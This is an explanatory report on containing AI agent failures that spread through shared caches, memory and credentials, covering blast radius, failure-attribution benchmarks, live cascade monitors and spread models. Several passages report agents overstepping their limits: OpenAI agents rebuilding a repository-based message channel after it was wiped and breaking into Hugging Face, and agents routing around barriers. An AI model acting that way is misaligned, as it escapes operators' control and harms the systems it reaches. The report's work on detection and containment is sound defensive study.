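# Containing AI agent failures that spread through shared resources when the cause is unknown

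## What containment means when the cause is unknown

Containing an AI agent failure means limiting what it can reach or damage. An agent here is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions such as running code, writing files or sending requests. Many organisations now run agents side by side, often with the same credentials, caches, memory stores and cloud machines. A fault in one agent can spread to others, and operators often have to act before anyone has found where it began.

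Suppose a retailer runs six agents. One reads supplier websites and saves product data in a cache, a store of recent results that other agents can use instead of looking up the data again. Another writes product pages from that cache. A planning agent uses the same cache to work out what stock to buy and saves its conclusions in a shared memory store. Two more agents read that memory, one to answer supplier emails and the other to place orders. The last agent does payroll on a separate system. On Tuesday morning the ordering agent buys 40,000 kettles instead of 400, and the next batch of orders goes out at noon. The wrong number could have come from a misread web page, a stale cache entry, a bad plan, an old note in the memory, a changed setting, or one odd output from the ordering agent itself.

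The origin of a failure is the first faulty output, instruction, setting or decision. A shared resource is anything more than one agent can read, write or use, such as the cache, the memory, a credential, a network path or a set of model weights. An agent or store is exposed if it has taken in data from a faulty source since the fault arose. Quarantining exposed agents means pausing them and holding their outputs until someone has cleared them. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, and the retailer has to contain the failure by noon without it.

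### Why the origin may stay unidentified

Rerunning an agent often fails to reveal the cause of a fault, because a language model picks each piece of its output partly at random. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. The runs mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) but agreed less on what they passed to those tools (0.69). When two runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures have probably changed, and most of the variation in what the agents passed to their tools did no harm. However, *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found 515 pairings of a model and a task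 in which the same model succeeded on some runs and failed on others under identical conditions, so a clean rerun proves little about the run that failed. Developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, chance in sampling, a condition in the environment or some mix of these (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

Conditions also change outside the laboratory. A replay depends on the model version, the documents the agent retrieved and the provider's routing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a provider may update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the inquiry.

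Logs would settle many of these questions if they recorded the right information. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent calling a database but omits both the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. Retries, fallbacks, human approvals and handoffs between agents rarely appear as identifiable steps. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field the log format leaves out, nobody can decide from the log whether an agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. For the retailer, the missing field might be the time each agent read the memory. Few systems protect their records from undetected changes. In the paper's test, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is a weak reason to skip these steps.

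Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how fast they decay. The contents of the chips' working memory go first, followed closely by the context window, the text that the model actually had as input, which usually vanishes with the request unless somebody logged it. The weights and training data last longest, but the developer normally holds them, out of reach of the firm that first noticed the harm. Agents' own memory systems may not support tracing and investigation well enough, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Even before an inquiry starts, therefore, pausing an agent can preserve evidence that terminating it would destroy.

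A fault can also spread before it causes any symptoms. A bad cache entry does no visible harm until an agent acts on it, and by then other agents may have read it too. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this in seven test workflows. In the median case where the alarm came late, the fault had already reached 48% of the tasks it would eventually reach.

Even good evidence may leave too many possible causes to choose from. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented incident in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, an instruction hidden in the assistant's input, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. The model's provider, who can inspect the training data, traces the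 behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm can show that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. An outside regulator examining the same incident can show that the harm is systematic but cannot distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs.

Sometimes no single step was decisive. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions. Such harm can only be accurately attributed to all the agents together.

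Investigators may also agree on the step but disagree about why the model took it. The intermediate reasoning that many models write out is among the best evidence available, but Reid and colleagues note that it does not always match the strategy the model then follows. Methods for examining a model's internals, such as tracing an output back to particular training examples, are approximate in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun would treat the results as indicators rather than proof.

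### Where it began, why it arose, and who is acting

"Unknown cause" can mean that responders don't know where the fault began, why it arose, or which agent or person is acting now. In practice, they may know one of these without knowing the others.

People can locate and stop a failure without knowing its cause, as a case from mid-2025 shows. In AI Village, a public experiment that gives AI agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and shared files, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and that four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Anyone reading the chat afterwards could identify the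 first false statement, but a person ended the search without establishing why o3 had made it.

Shared credentials can hide which agent caused a failure. If five agents log in through one service account, the log may show which file was deleted and when, but not which agent deleted it. An operator can still cancel the credential without knowing which agent used it, but this locks out all five. Delegation can also hide which agent started a task. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. The log names the second agent but not the first.

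When containing a failure, it is usually more urgent to know where it is and who is involved than why it happened. The retailer can hold the noon orders without knowing how a language model misreads a web page. The cause becomes urgent when it is time to turn the systems back on, because a fault nobody understands may recur.

### Spread, common causes, and agents that work around barriers

Two agents can fail at the same time without either causing the other's failure. Engineers who study power grids and telecommunications have long distinguished failures that spread from failures that share a cause. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2015) defines a cascading failure as one in which trouble in one system causes trouble in another, and a common-cause failure as one in which several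 systems fail from a shared condition, such as a flood. It also lists escalating failures, where one disruption worsens another that arose independently. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) defines common-cause failure more strictly. At least two components must fail or degrade within defined component boundaries, close enough in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt, and through a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples them.

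For agents, the shared condition is often the model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cascading reliability failures, in which one agent's error spreads through the network, from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share a weakness and fail on the same input. Even models from different developers can have many weaknesses in common. Kim and colleagues, cited in the 2026 Australian report, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

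Closing a channel helps if the failure is spreading through it, but not if the agents are failing separately for the same reason. For example, shutting down a shared cache stops a bad entry from passing between agents. It doesn't help if every agent misreads the same supplier page because they all run on the same model, and replacing a failed agent with a fresh copy then brings the fault back. Timing can help distinguish the two cases, since a spreading failure must occur in one agent before it passes through a link to another, but it is weak evidence when the agents share both a cache and a model.

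A second distinction is whether the barrier has to stop an accidental fault or an agent that can search for a way around it. A corrupted number in the retailer's cache spreads only when something reads it, so blocking the cache stops it from spreading from there. An agent pursuing a goal may look for another route when it is blocked, even without ill intent, because finding ways past obstacles is much of what makes agents useful. The barrier then has to cover every path the agent can find, not just the paths an accidental fault happens to take, and it is only as strong as its weakest point. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI wiped a package repository that its agents had turned into a message board, and newly started agents had built another within two days. Zhan and colleagues limit their system's guarantees to faults and agents that do not adaptively evade it.

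Without knowing the cause, the operator may not be able to tell which of these situations applies. It is safer to assume the harder one, but that means closing routes the failure has not yet used, and healthy agents may depend on them.

### Where agents share

A survey of work up to June 2026 gives a map of the places where a fault can cross. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, sort the research by five boundaries:

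- User and agent: whether what a user types remains a request or starts to control the agent.
- Agent and tool: whether a tool only extends what the agent can do, or its descriptions and results start to steer the agent's choices.
- Agent and execution: whether something can still check, delay or block a decision before it becomes an action.
- Agent and agent: whether one agent's message remains a contribution or becomes an order that others follow unchecked.
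- System and environment: whether web pages, emails and retrieved documents remain observations or acquire the authority of commands.

In the retailer's system, product data from supplier sites crosses the boundary between system and environment. It passes between agents through the cache and memory, then leads to a purchase at the boundary between agent and execution. A tool is also a shared resource when several agents use it, and a user's input can outlast the conversation if an agent stores it in memory. Jing and colleagues consider faults in memory especially troublesome because memory both hides and preserves them. They find research on isolating agents from one another and recovering persistent state less systematic than research on attacks through users or web pages.

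They assign each failure to a primary boundary, the earliest one at which isolation broke, and count everything later as propagation. That works for classifying papers, but during an incident responders don't know which break came first. The scheme is also less useful for plain mistakes, because a transfer violates a boundary only if it exceeds the trust, authority, capability or state that the interface permits. If an agent misreads a carton size and saves it, properly labelled with its source, in a cache it may write to, it has broken no boundary, but the error can still lead to an order for 40,000 kettles.

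### What a failure could reach and what it has reached

The blast radius of a failing agent is everything it could damage, directly or through others, given its present access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formal version for chains in which one agent delegates to the next. For an agent *p* it is

BR(*p*) = R(S(*p*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β_max − β_consumed}

Here R(S(*p*)) is the set of resources that the agent's permissions let it reach. The operator assigns each resource *r* a damage weight between 0 and 1 at deployment. The agent also has a damage budget, β_max, and earlier actions have used part of it. If the budget is 0.5 and 0.3 has been used, only 0.2 remains, so a database of weight 0.3 is outside the radius even though the agent's permissions cover it. A delegated agent can only receive narrower permissions and a smaller remaining budget, so the radius cannot grow from one agent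 to the next in a delegation chain.

Data can spread outside the chain of delegation. The retailer's web-reading agent may not be allowed to place orders, but a number it saves to a shared store can affect the orders another agent places, without either agent exceeding its permissions. Looking only at each agent's own permissions therefore understates what a fault can do through that store.

A fault may also be able to reach agents it hasn't reached yet. Suppose the retailer has six agents: A (web reading), B (product pages), C (planning), D (supplier email), E (ordering) and F (payroll). A writes a bad entry to the cache, recording a carton of 100 kettles as a single kettle, and B and C read it. D then reads the shared memory. C never reads that memory, but it later writes its plan there, and E reads the plan. The fault hasn't reached D, which read the memory before C wrote to it, but it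 could if D reads the memory again. It can't reach F this way because F shares nothing with the other agents.

B, C, D and E are all within reach of A's mistake, since each is connected to the cache or the memory. Only B, C and E are exposed, because D read the memory before the bad plan was in it. Timed tracing in Zhan and colleagues' system is based on this order of reads and writes. It marks an agent only if the agent used faulty data after the data became faulty. Applying such a rule requires a provenance graph, which is a record of which agent or output consumed which earlier output, and when.

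If the retailer doesn't know that A was at fault, it sees only E's order. It can trace the order back from E to the memory, then to C, then to the cache and A, but the fault could have entered at any of these points. Each possibility gives a different list of agents to pause.

| Where the fault began | Agents to pause |
|---|---|
| A's cache entry | A, B, C, E |
| C's planning, from a correct cache entry | C, E |
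| An older memory entry, from before D's read | D, E and whichever agent wrote it |
| E's own output | E |
| A setting that A to E all load | A, B, C, D, E |

E is on every list, so pausing it is an easy decision, but in four of the five cases that is not enough. D was clean when we assumed the fault started with A, but it becomes suspect again if an older memory entry might be to blame. Whether an agent counts as exposed therefore depends on where we assume the fault started. Without such an assumption, the cautious course is to pause A through E and release agents as possible causes are ruled out. F keeps running only because it shares nothing with the others. If payroll ran on the same model as the other agents, that model would be a shared resource and might be the source of the fault.

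### The available responses

There are six broad responses, and they differ a good deal in how much one has to know before using them.

| Response | What one must know |
|---|---|
| Limit access beforehand | What each agent needs for its task; nothing about the fault |
| Trip on a visible effect | What harm looks like, and what level is normal |
| Close the shared channel | Which channel carries the fault, and what other routes exist |
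| Quarantine the exposed | Where the fault may have entered, and who read what afterwards |
| Stop everything | That something is wrong, and where every agent is running |
| Restore a saved state | When the fault arose, and what a restore cannot undo |

Limits on access require the least knowledge of a failure's cause because they are in place before the failure happens. The usual tool is a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts the files, network, credentials and computing resources a program can use. It also controls egress, the traffic and actions that leave it for other systems. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes such limits as nested layers, in this order: process isolation, file isolation, network restrictions, rate limits on requests and a spending cap. Each layer takes away some capability, so the hard part is finding the tightest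 limits under which the agent can still do its job.

A trip works like a circuit breaker in a cloud service. A rule that blocks any order above 5,000 units would have blocked the kettle order whatever its cause. The same rule would have let through an order for 4,000, and it would not correct the false carton size on the product pages.

Closing a channel or stopping an agent is quick, but it can achieve very little if done too late or in the wrong place. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home service where a planning agent had issued a corrupted device schedule. When the alarm came late, rejecting the schedule at its source let through 13 faulty lamp commands per run, as many as doing nothing, because the household assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device command stopped all 13, but also blocked ten correct commands from an unrelated automation agent.

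Operators have to find everything that is running before they can stop it all. Reid and colleagues describe supervising agents that start helpers and are then shut down while the helpers keep running unnoticed. They propose a shutdown that passes from each agent to those it started, with time limits and caps on the number of agents in case the signal doesn't arrive. Someone also needs the authority to order the shutdown.

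Rollback, which restores a system to an earlier saved state, removes a fault only if that state was saved before the fault entered. If the retailer restores Monday night's copy and the bad entry dates from Monday afternoon, the bad entry is restored too. Even a clean copy may not be enough, because a restored agent can reread the fault from a cache that nobody cleaned. Rollback also can't recall an order that a supplier has already shipped. Jing and colleagues judge rollback much harder in systems of several agents with shared memory than for a single agent.

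According to the same survey, "containment is difficult without diagnosis". Quarantine and rollback work only as well as someone has identified when and where the fault entered. Access limits, trips and a full stop depend less on diagnosis, but they cause work to be lost. Before noon the retailer can withdraw E's right to place orders, block both stores and pause A to D without knowing about the carton. D can resume answering suppliers from a clean copy of the memory once someone has ruled out the older entries and the common setting as causes.

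## Can the origin of a failure be found in time? Tests of failure attribution

The retailer could pause fewer agents if someone worked out before noon where the wrong number came from. In tests of this problem, a method receives the log of a failed run by several agents and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Most researchers define the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The visible symptom is a poor guide to the origin. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) points out that a wrong figure in one agent's output may have come from an upstream agent or from misreading a correct figure, and that agents sometimes correct an early error before it matters.

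### Who&When, the 2025 starting point

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions that required web browsing, file reading and similar work. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the specific question, and these logs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and average about 52 steps.

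Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. They marked 15–30% of their own labels as uncertain and then settled those cases by discussion, so the answer key depends partly on their judgement.

The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the culprit in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading step by step until it saw a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. On average, reading everything at once was best for naming the agent (53.5% correct), and going step by step was best for naming the step (14.2%). In half of the tests behind these averages, GPT-4o had the correct answer to the agents' question, which nobody has during an incident. Without that answer, the step-by-step method found the decisive step in 15.3% of the short logs, worse than random guessing (19.1%), and in 8.8% of the long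 ones, better than guessing (4.2%). On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to almost zero.

Near misses were more common. On the long logs, the model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the correct step 43% of the time. All three methods also identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures overall. That is useful to a developer deciding which agent to improve, but much less useful to an operator who has two hours to deal with a single incident.

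### What the 2026 methods add

Scores have risen considerably since then. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a filter called DuoTrace to shorten the log before a language model reads it. They train a small neural network only on successful runs, until it can reproduce the features of a normal step: who acts, with which tool, on what content, and how that content relates to the task and to earlier steps. The network reproduces unusual steps badly, so the size of its error is used as a suspicion score. The score is higher still if a step looks much more unusual than the step that called it. DuoTrace keeps the most suspicious fifth of the steps, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls, and the language model picks the source of the failure from these.

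The paper compares this with older approaches on Who&When:

| Method | What it does | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | Replays the task and compares runs | 57.6% | 29.3% |
| CDC-MAS | Infers causes from the recorded steps | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 | Reads the log | 44.6% | 16.3% |
| CORRECT | Reads the log with patterns from past errors | 62.5% | 41.9% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Reads the filtered log | 72.3% | 50.0% |

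The 50% result is largely due to the short logs. The best combination found the right step 31.0% of the time on the longer Magentic-One logs and 22.9% of the time on a set of real-world logs from another benchmark.

Running time is less of a problem. DuoTrace cut CORRECT's running time on the Magentic-One logs from 81.4 minutes to 33.1. If those are totals for all 58 logs, as seems likely, an answer takes about half a minute. The retailer would have an answer well before noon, although it would probably identify the wrong step.

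The newest work has reduced computation more than it has improved accuracy. Luo, Ling and Fang reran ten earlier methods on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Their own method works backward from the final result and gives a model mainly the steps that helped produce it. It beat the best earlier method in each setting by only 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points, but used 66–90% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, so the best achievable scores are probably somewhat higher.

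All of these methods work on more or less complete logs of runs that have ended and are known to have failed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested damaged logs by blanking out a fifth of the text fields at random. The step accuracy of their best combination on the long logs fell only from 31.0% to 29.3%. But they left intact the record of which step called which. Real logs often lack that record when agents share an account or delegate tasks.

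### Naming the origin during the run

To stop a failure while it is still spreading, an operator needs an answer sooner. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that updates after every turn. For each pair of agents *i* and *j*, it estimates how much *i*'s activity helps predict what *j* does next, beyond what *j*'s own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and execution, then combines them into a matrix whose entry *A*(*i*, *j*) is the influence of agent *i* on agent *j*.

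CASPIAN watches the two largest singular values of this matrix, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the main pattern of influence and of the next strongest. The gap between them is

*g* = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

In a cascade, influence grows while the gap shrinks, because separate streams of influence begin to reinforce each other. Influence may also grow when agents are merely busy, but the gap stays wide. CASPIAN starts a watch when it detects both growing influence and a shrinking gap. It confirms the cascade at once if a strong enough path runs through the agents and the pattern either shifts abruptly or spreads over several channels. Otherwise, it waits to check whether the signs persist. It then identifies the origin as the agent that had the largest total outgoing influence on the others when the watch began.

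The tests covered 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, each run in four frameworks for building teams of agents. In one of them, AutoGen, CASPIAN detected 86.8% of the cascades with its threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of the harmless runs. It detected 79.2% within five turns of the attack. A language model that read the complete log afterwards detected 71.3%. For the cascades it detected, CASPIAN identified the correct origin 73–86% of the time, depending on the framework and benchmark, with an average delay of 1.5 to 2.7 turns. It added less than 1% to the running time.

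These are good results for a live monitor, but most of its alarms would be false if cascades were rare. If one run in a hundred contained a cascade, then out of 10,000 runs CASPIAN would catch about 87 of the 100 cascades and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. The monitor also needs records from all four channels. With messages alone, its detection rate in the pooled tests fell from 79.0% to 61.2%.

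The larger doubt is whether it would detect an ordinary mistake. All the cascades in the tests began with a deliberate attack, which tends to change how agents interact. After the retailer's carton error, the agents would exchange the same kinds of messages and use the same tools as usual, with one number wrong, so there might be no surge of influence.

### When several errors combine

Replay methods rerun a task, sometimes with one step corrected, to check whether the outcome changes. They work poorly when two errors would each have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose the retailer's web-reading agent misread the carton size and the ordering agent independently added two zeros. Correcting only the carton size leaves the order wrong if the ordering agent repeats its mistake in the rerun, and correcting only the zeros leaves it wrong too. *ReCast* (2026) defines a decisive error by this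 kind of rerun, so neither mistake counts as decisive. Who&When's definition assumes that all the later steps also go right, so the carton size would be the decisive error.

A chain of errors creates the opposite problem, because correcting any one of several steps might have saved the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual convention of attributing the failure to the earliest of these steps. This makes scoring possible, but a later step may be the easiest place to stop the next failure. Replay also has a practical drawback during an incident, because rerunning the ordering agent will buy more kettles unless its tools are simulated.

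Causal methods try to work out from the record which steps or agents influenced the result, but a step can easily influence the result without being wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. Tracing the information back to its source leads to the program, which was right. Giving a model a map of which steps depended on which improved its accuracy on some sets of logs but not on others. Adding a check, at selected handoffs, of whether the receiving agent had used its source correctly raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets tested.

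If two faults arise at about the same time, their effects merge wherever both reach the same agent. CASPIAN's rule returns only the agent with the most outgoing influence, so it would miss a less influential second source, which might keep running.

Models that read logs can also miss a second error. A model that stops at the first mistake may stop at a harmless one. One that discards half of the log also discards any errors in that half, and one that reads the whole log at once tends to lose details. According to *DCFA* (2026), relying on a model's own reasoning often gives shallow results, and worse ones on long logs.

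A model may also believe what the agents wrote about themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the same investigation, wrote that the outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. The models that did this analysis were much newer than those in most of the benchmark tests.

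Some of the poor scores may arise because the tests require a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several defensible explanations, and that models score much better when the evaluation accounts for experts' differing views. This is consistent with the Who&When annotators' uncertainty. Allowing for several explanations helps an operator only if the method reports all the candidates, since any cause it leaves out may still be active.

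A shortlist may therefore be more useful for containment than a single name. The 20% of steps that DuoTrace ranked as most suspicious included the labelled step in 91% of the long logs and 98% of the short ones. But 20% of a 52-step log is about ten steps, which could easily involve most of a team of five agents.

### Diagnose first or contain first?

One side of the dispute holds that containment without diagnosis is guesswork. Jing, Hu and colleagues take roughly this view in their survey, and the need for deeper inquiry became a public issue after the Hugging Face break-in. On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of serious incidents. Investigators would establish which models acted, under what conditions and with what safeguards, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would also check whether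 the developer's planned fixes dealt with the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to get basic facts out sooner.

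Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal agency to do this work, with powers like those of the US board that investigates plane crashes (Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their case). For now, access depends on the companies. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other groups, but Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the research teams' members and choose which staff they speak to.

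Developers have good reason to find out why a model did something before drawing conclusions about it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have investigated a model's alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. A developer who skips this step might retrain a model to remove a motive it never had and leave the real cause in place.

The other side holds that containment needs only the set of exposed agents, however the fault arose. The system described in *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that people can limit damage without finding the agent at fault. In one example, an assistant planning a trip on a $3,000 budget picks lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Both are real offers, but together they exceed the budget by $600. Dittany catches the overspend because it has already worked out from the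 user's request what each result must satisfy. It can then keep the transport and look for cheaper lodging without identifying which agent made the mistake. On 9,000 tasks, this raised the share completed correctly from 58.0% to 84.8%, while using 17.9% more tokens. A method that restored an earlier state and tried again reached only 58.2%.

However, Dittany's checks caught only 79% of the failures, and they are limited to violations of requirements that a person or model has spelled out. Repairing one task also doesn't help other agents that have already read a bad value.

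The two sides are mostly discussing different decisions. Stopping further harm doesn't require knowing the origin of the failure. OpenAI, for example, could have shut down its agents before anyone had studied their motives. Restarting safely requires knowing the origin, because someone has to show that the fault isn't still in a cache, a setting or the model itself. Preventing a recurrence requires the most knowledge, because the developer needs to know why the fault arose as well as where.

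The contain-first side is right that the choice of which agents to pause depends on which were exposed, but as the retailer's five lists showed, the exposed set depends on where the fault began. Diagnosis therefore reduces the number of agents to pause. Tracing backward from the symptom, as Zhan, Forough and colleagues' Airlock does, can also reduce it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten agents are running, exactly one is faulty, and the fault hasn't spread. An attribution method identifies one suspect and is right half the time, which is close to the average accuracy for identifying the responsible agent in the original Who&When tests. Stopping a healthy agent is a loss of 1, stopping the faulty one is no loss, and leaving the faulty one running is a loss of *L*.

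Suppose the operator stops only the suspect. Half the time this solves the problem for free. The other half, the operator pays 1 for stopping a healthy agent and *L* for missing the fault. The average cost is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (*L* + 1) = 0.5*L* + 0.5

Stopping all ten agents always results in a loss of 9, because nine of them are healthy. The two options result in the same loss when *L* is 17, so stopping all ten results in a smaller loss when *L* is above 17.

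Better attribution raises this threshold. If the method is right with probability *p*, the threshold is 9/(1 − *p*) − 1. It is about 31 at 72%, roughly the best agent accuracy in the DuoTrace tests, and 9 for a random guess among the ten agents.

Now suppose the fault has reached other agents, nobody knows which, and the operator loses *L* if even one faulty agent keeps running. Stopping a single suspect no longer prevents the loss, even if that suspect is the origin. Stopping every agent also does less harm than before, because fewer of them are healthy. If a wrong guess is equally likely to be any of the other nine agents, the losses are as follows.

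| Other agents affected | Stop the suspect only | Stop all ten | Stopping all is cheaper when *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5*L* + 0.5 | 9 | 17 |
| 1 | *L* + 0.44 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 4 | *L* + 0.28 | 5 | 4.7 |

If the failure spreads to just one other agent, the threshold falls by more than half. Attribution on its own also becomes nearly useless, because even a method that always identified the origin would raise the threshold in the second row only from 7.6 to 8. Knowing the origin becomes useful again if the operator also has a record of who read what, because the two together show which other agents to stop.

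Stopping a few suspects is often better than stopping one agent or all ten. In the earlier case without spread, if the method gives three suspects and the faulty agent is among them nine times out of ten, stopping all three has an average loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (3 + *L*), or 2.1 + 0.1*L*. This is lower than the average loss from stopping a single suspect once *L* exceeds 4, and lower than the loss from stopping all ten agents until *L* reaches 69.

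The example treats stopping as a single decision, but a real operator can pause everything and release agents later. A short pause may cost the retailer very little. But if the retailer then releases four of its five connected agents because a method that is right half the time has blamed the fifth, it takes the same risk as stopping only that agent at the start. The pause is useful if someone uses it to get better evidence, for example by comparing the carton size on the supplier's page with the size in the cache.

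## Experiments on how one error spreads through messages and shared memory

How many agents an operator should stop depends on how far the fault has spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread by planting one false claim at a time in teams built with six mainstream agent frameworks and counting the agents that came to rely on it.

The paper defines an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion would fail without it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count. The team has reached a false consensus once the share of adopters passes a set level and stays above it for several rounds.

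### A model of spread

Their model works like a model of an epidemic. Agents catch the claim from other agents whose messages they read, and occasionally drop it again. The probability that agent *i* holds the claim in the next round is

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. The average over all agents, *S*(*t*), is the share of the team that has adopted it.
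- *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads what agent *j* writes, and 0 if not.
- β is the probability that an agent adopts the claim in one round from one agent that holds it.
- δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, for instance by forgetting it or checking it.
- ∏ⱼ means multiplying the terms for all agents *j*.

The first half of the formula covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second half covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet. In each round, every agent that this agent reads has one chance to pass the claim on, and the product is the probability that none of them does.

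To estimate β and δ, the researchers ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each communication pattern, with a random code word in place of a claim. The best fit for β was 0.67 when all messages went through a central agent, 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 when everyone read everyone. δ was at most 0.025. An agent has no reason to reject a meaningless code word, so the low δ in these runs is only weak evidence about self-correction. But δ was also low (at most 0.1) in fits to runs with false claims.

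The formula assumes that each agent repeating the claim influences other agents independently. But agents that run on the same model may all accept the same claim or all reject it. The formula also assumes that the links between agents are fixed, whereas OpenAI's agents created a new one when they turned a package repository into a message board.

### A hub and a chain compared

Suppose two teams have five agents each. In the first, a planner exchanges messages with four workers, who never read one another's messages. In the second, each agent reads messages only from the agent before it. Both teams have the same invented values, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, so they differ only in how their agents are connected.

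If the planner starts with the false claim, after one round it still holds the claim with probability 0.9 and each worker has adopted it with probability 0.5, so the expected number of agents holding it is 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.9. After the second round, each worker's probability rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.675. The planner's probability is 0.88, because workers can pass the claim back to it, and the expected number rises to 3.6. In the chain, only the second agent can adopt the claim in the first round, so the expected number after that round is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4.

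| Where the claim starts | Adopters after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner at the hub | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| One of the workers | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| First agent in the chain | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Last agent in the chain | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A false claim that starts with the last agent in the chain never spreads, because no other agent reads that agent's output. It can still do the most damage, since the last agent may be the one that places orders.

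Xie and colleagues also derive a rule for whether a small error will grow at first. It grows if

β ρ(*A*) > δ

where *A* is the table of all the links *a*ᵢⱼ and ρ(*A*) is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, this measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. For the hub-shaped team ρ(*A*) is 2, so β ρ(*A*) is 1, well above 0.1. For a one-way chain ρ(*A*) is 0, because nothing ever loops back, so the rule predicts that the claim will fade.

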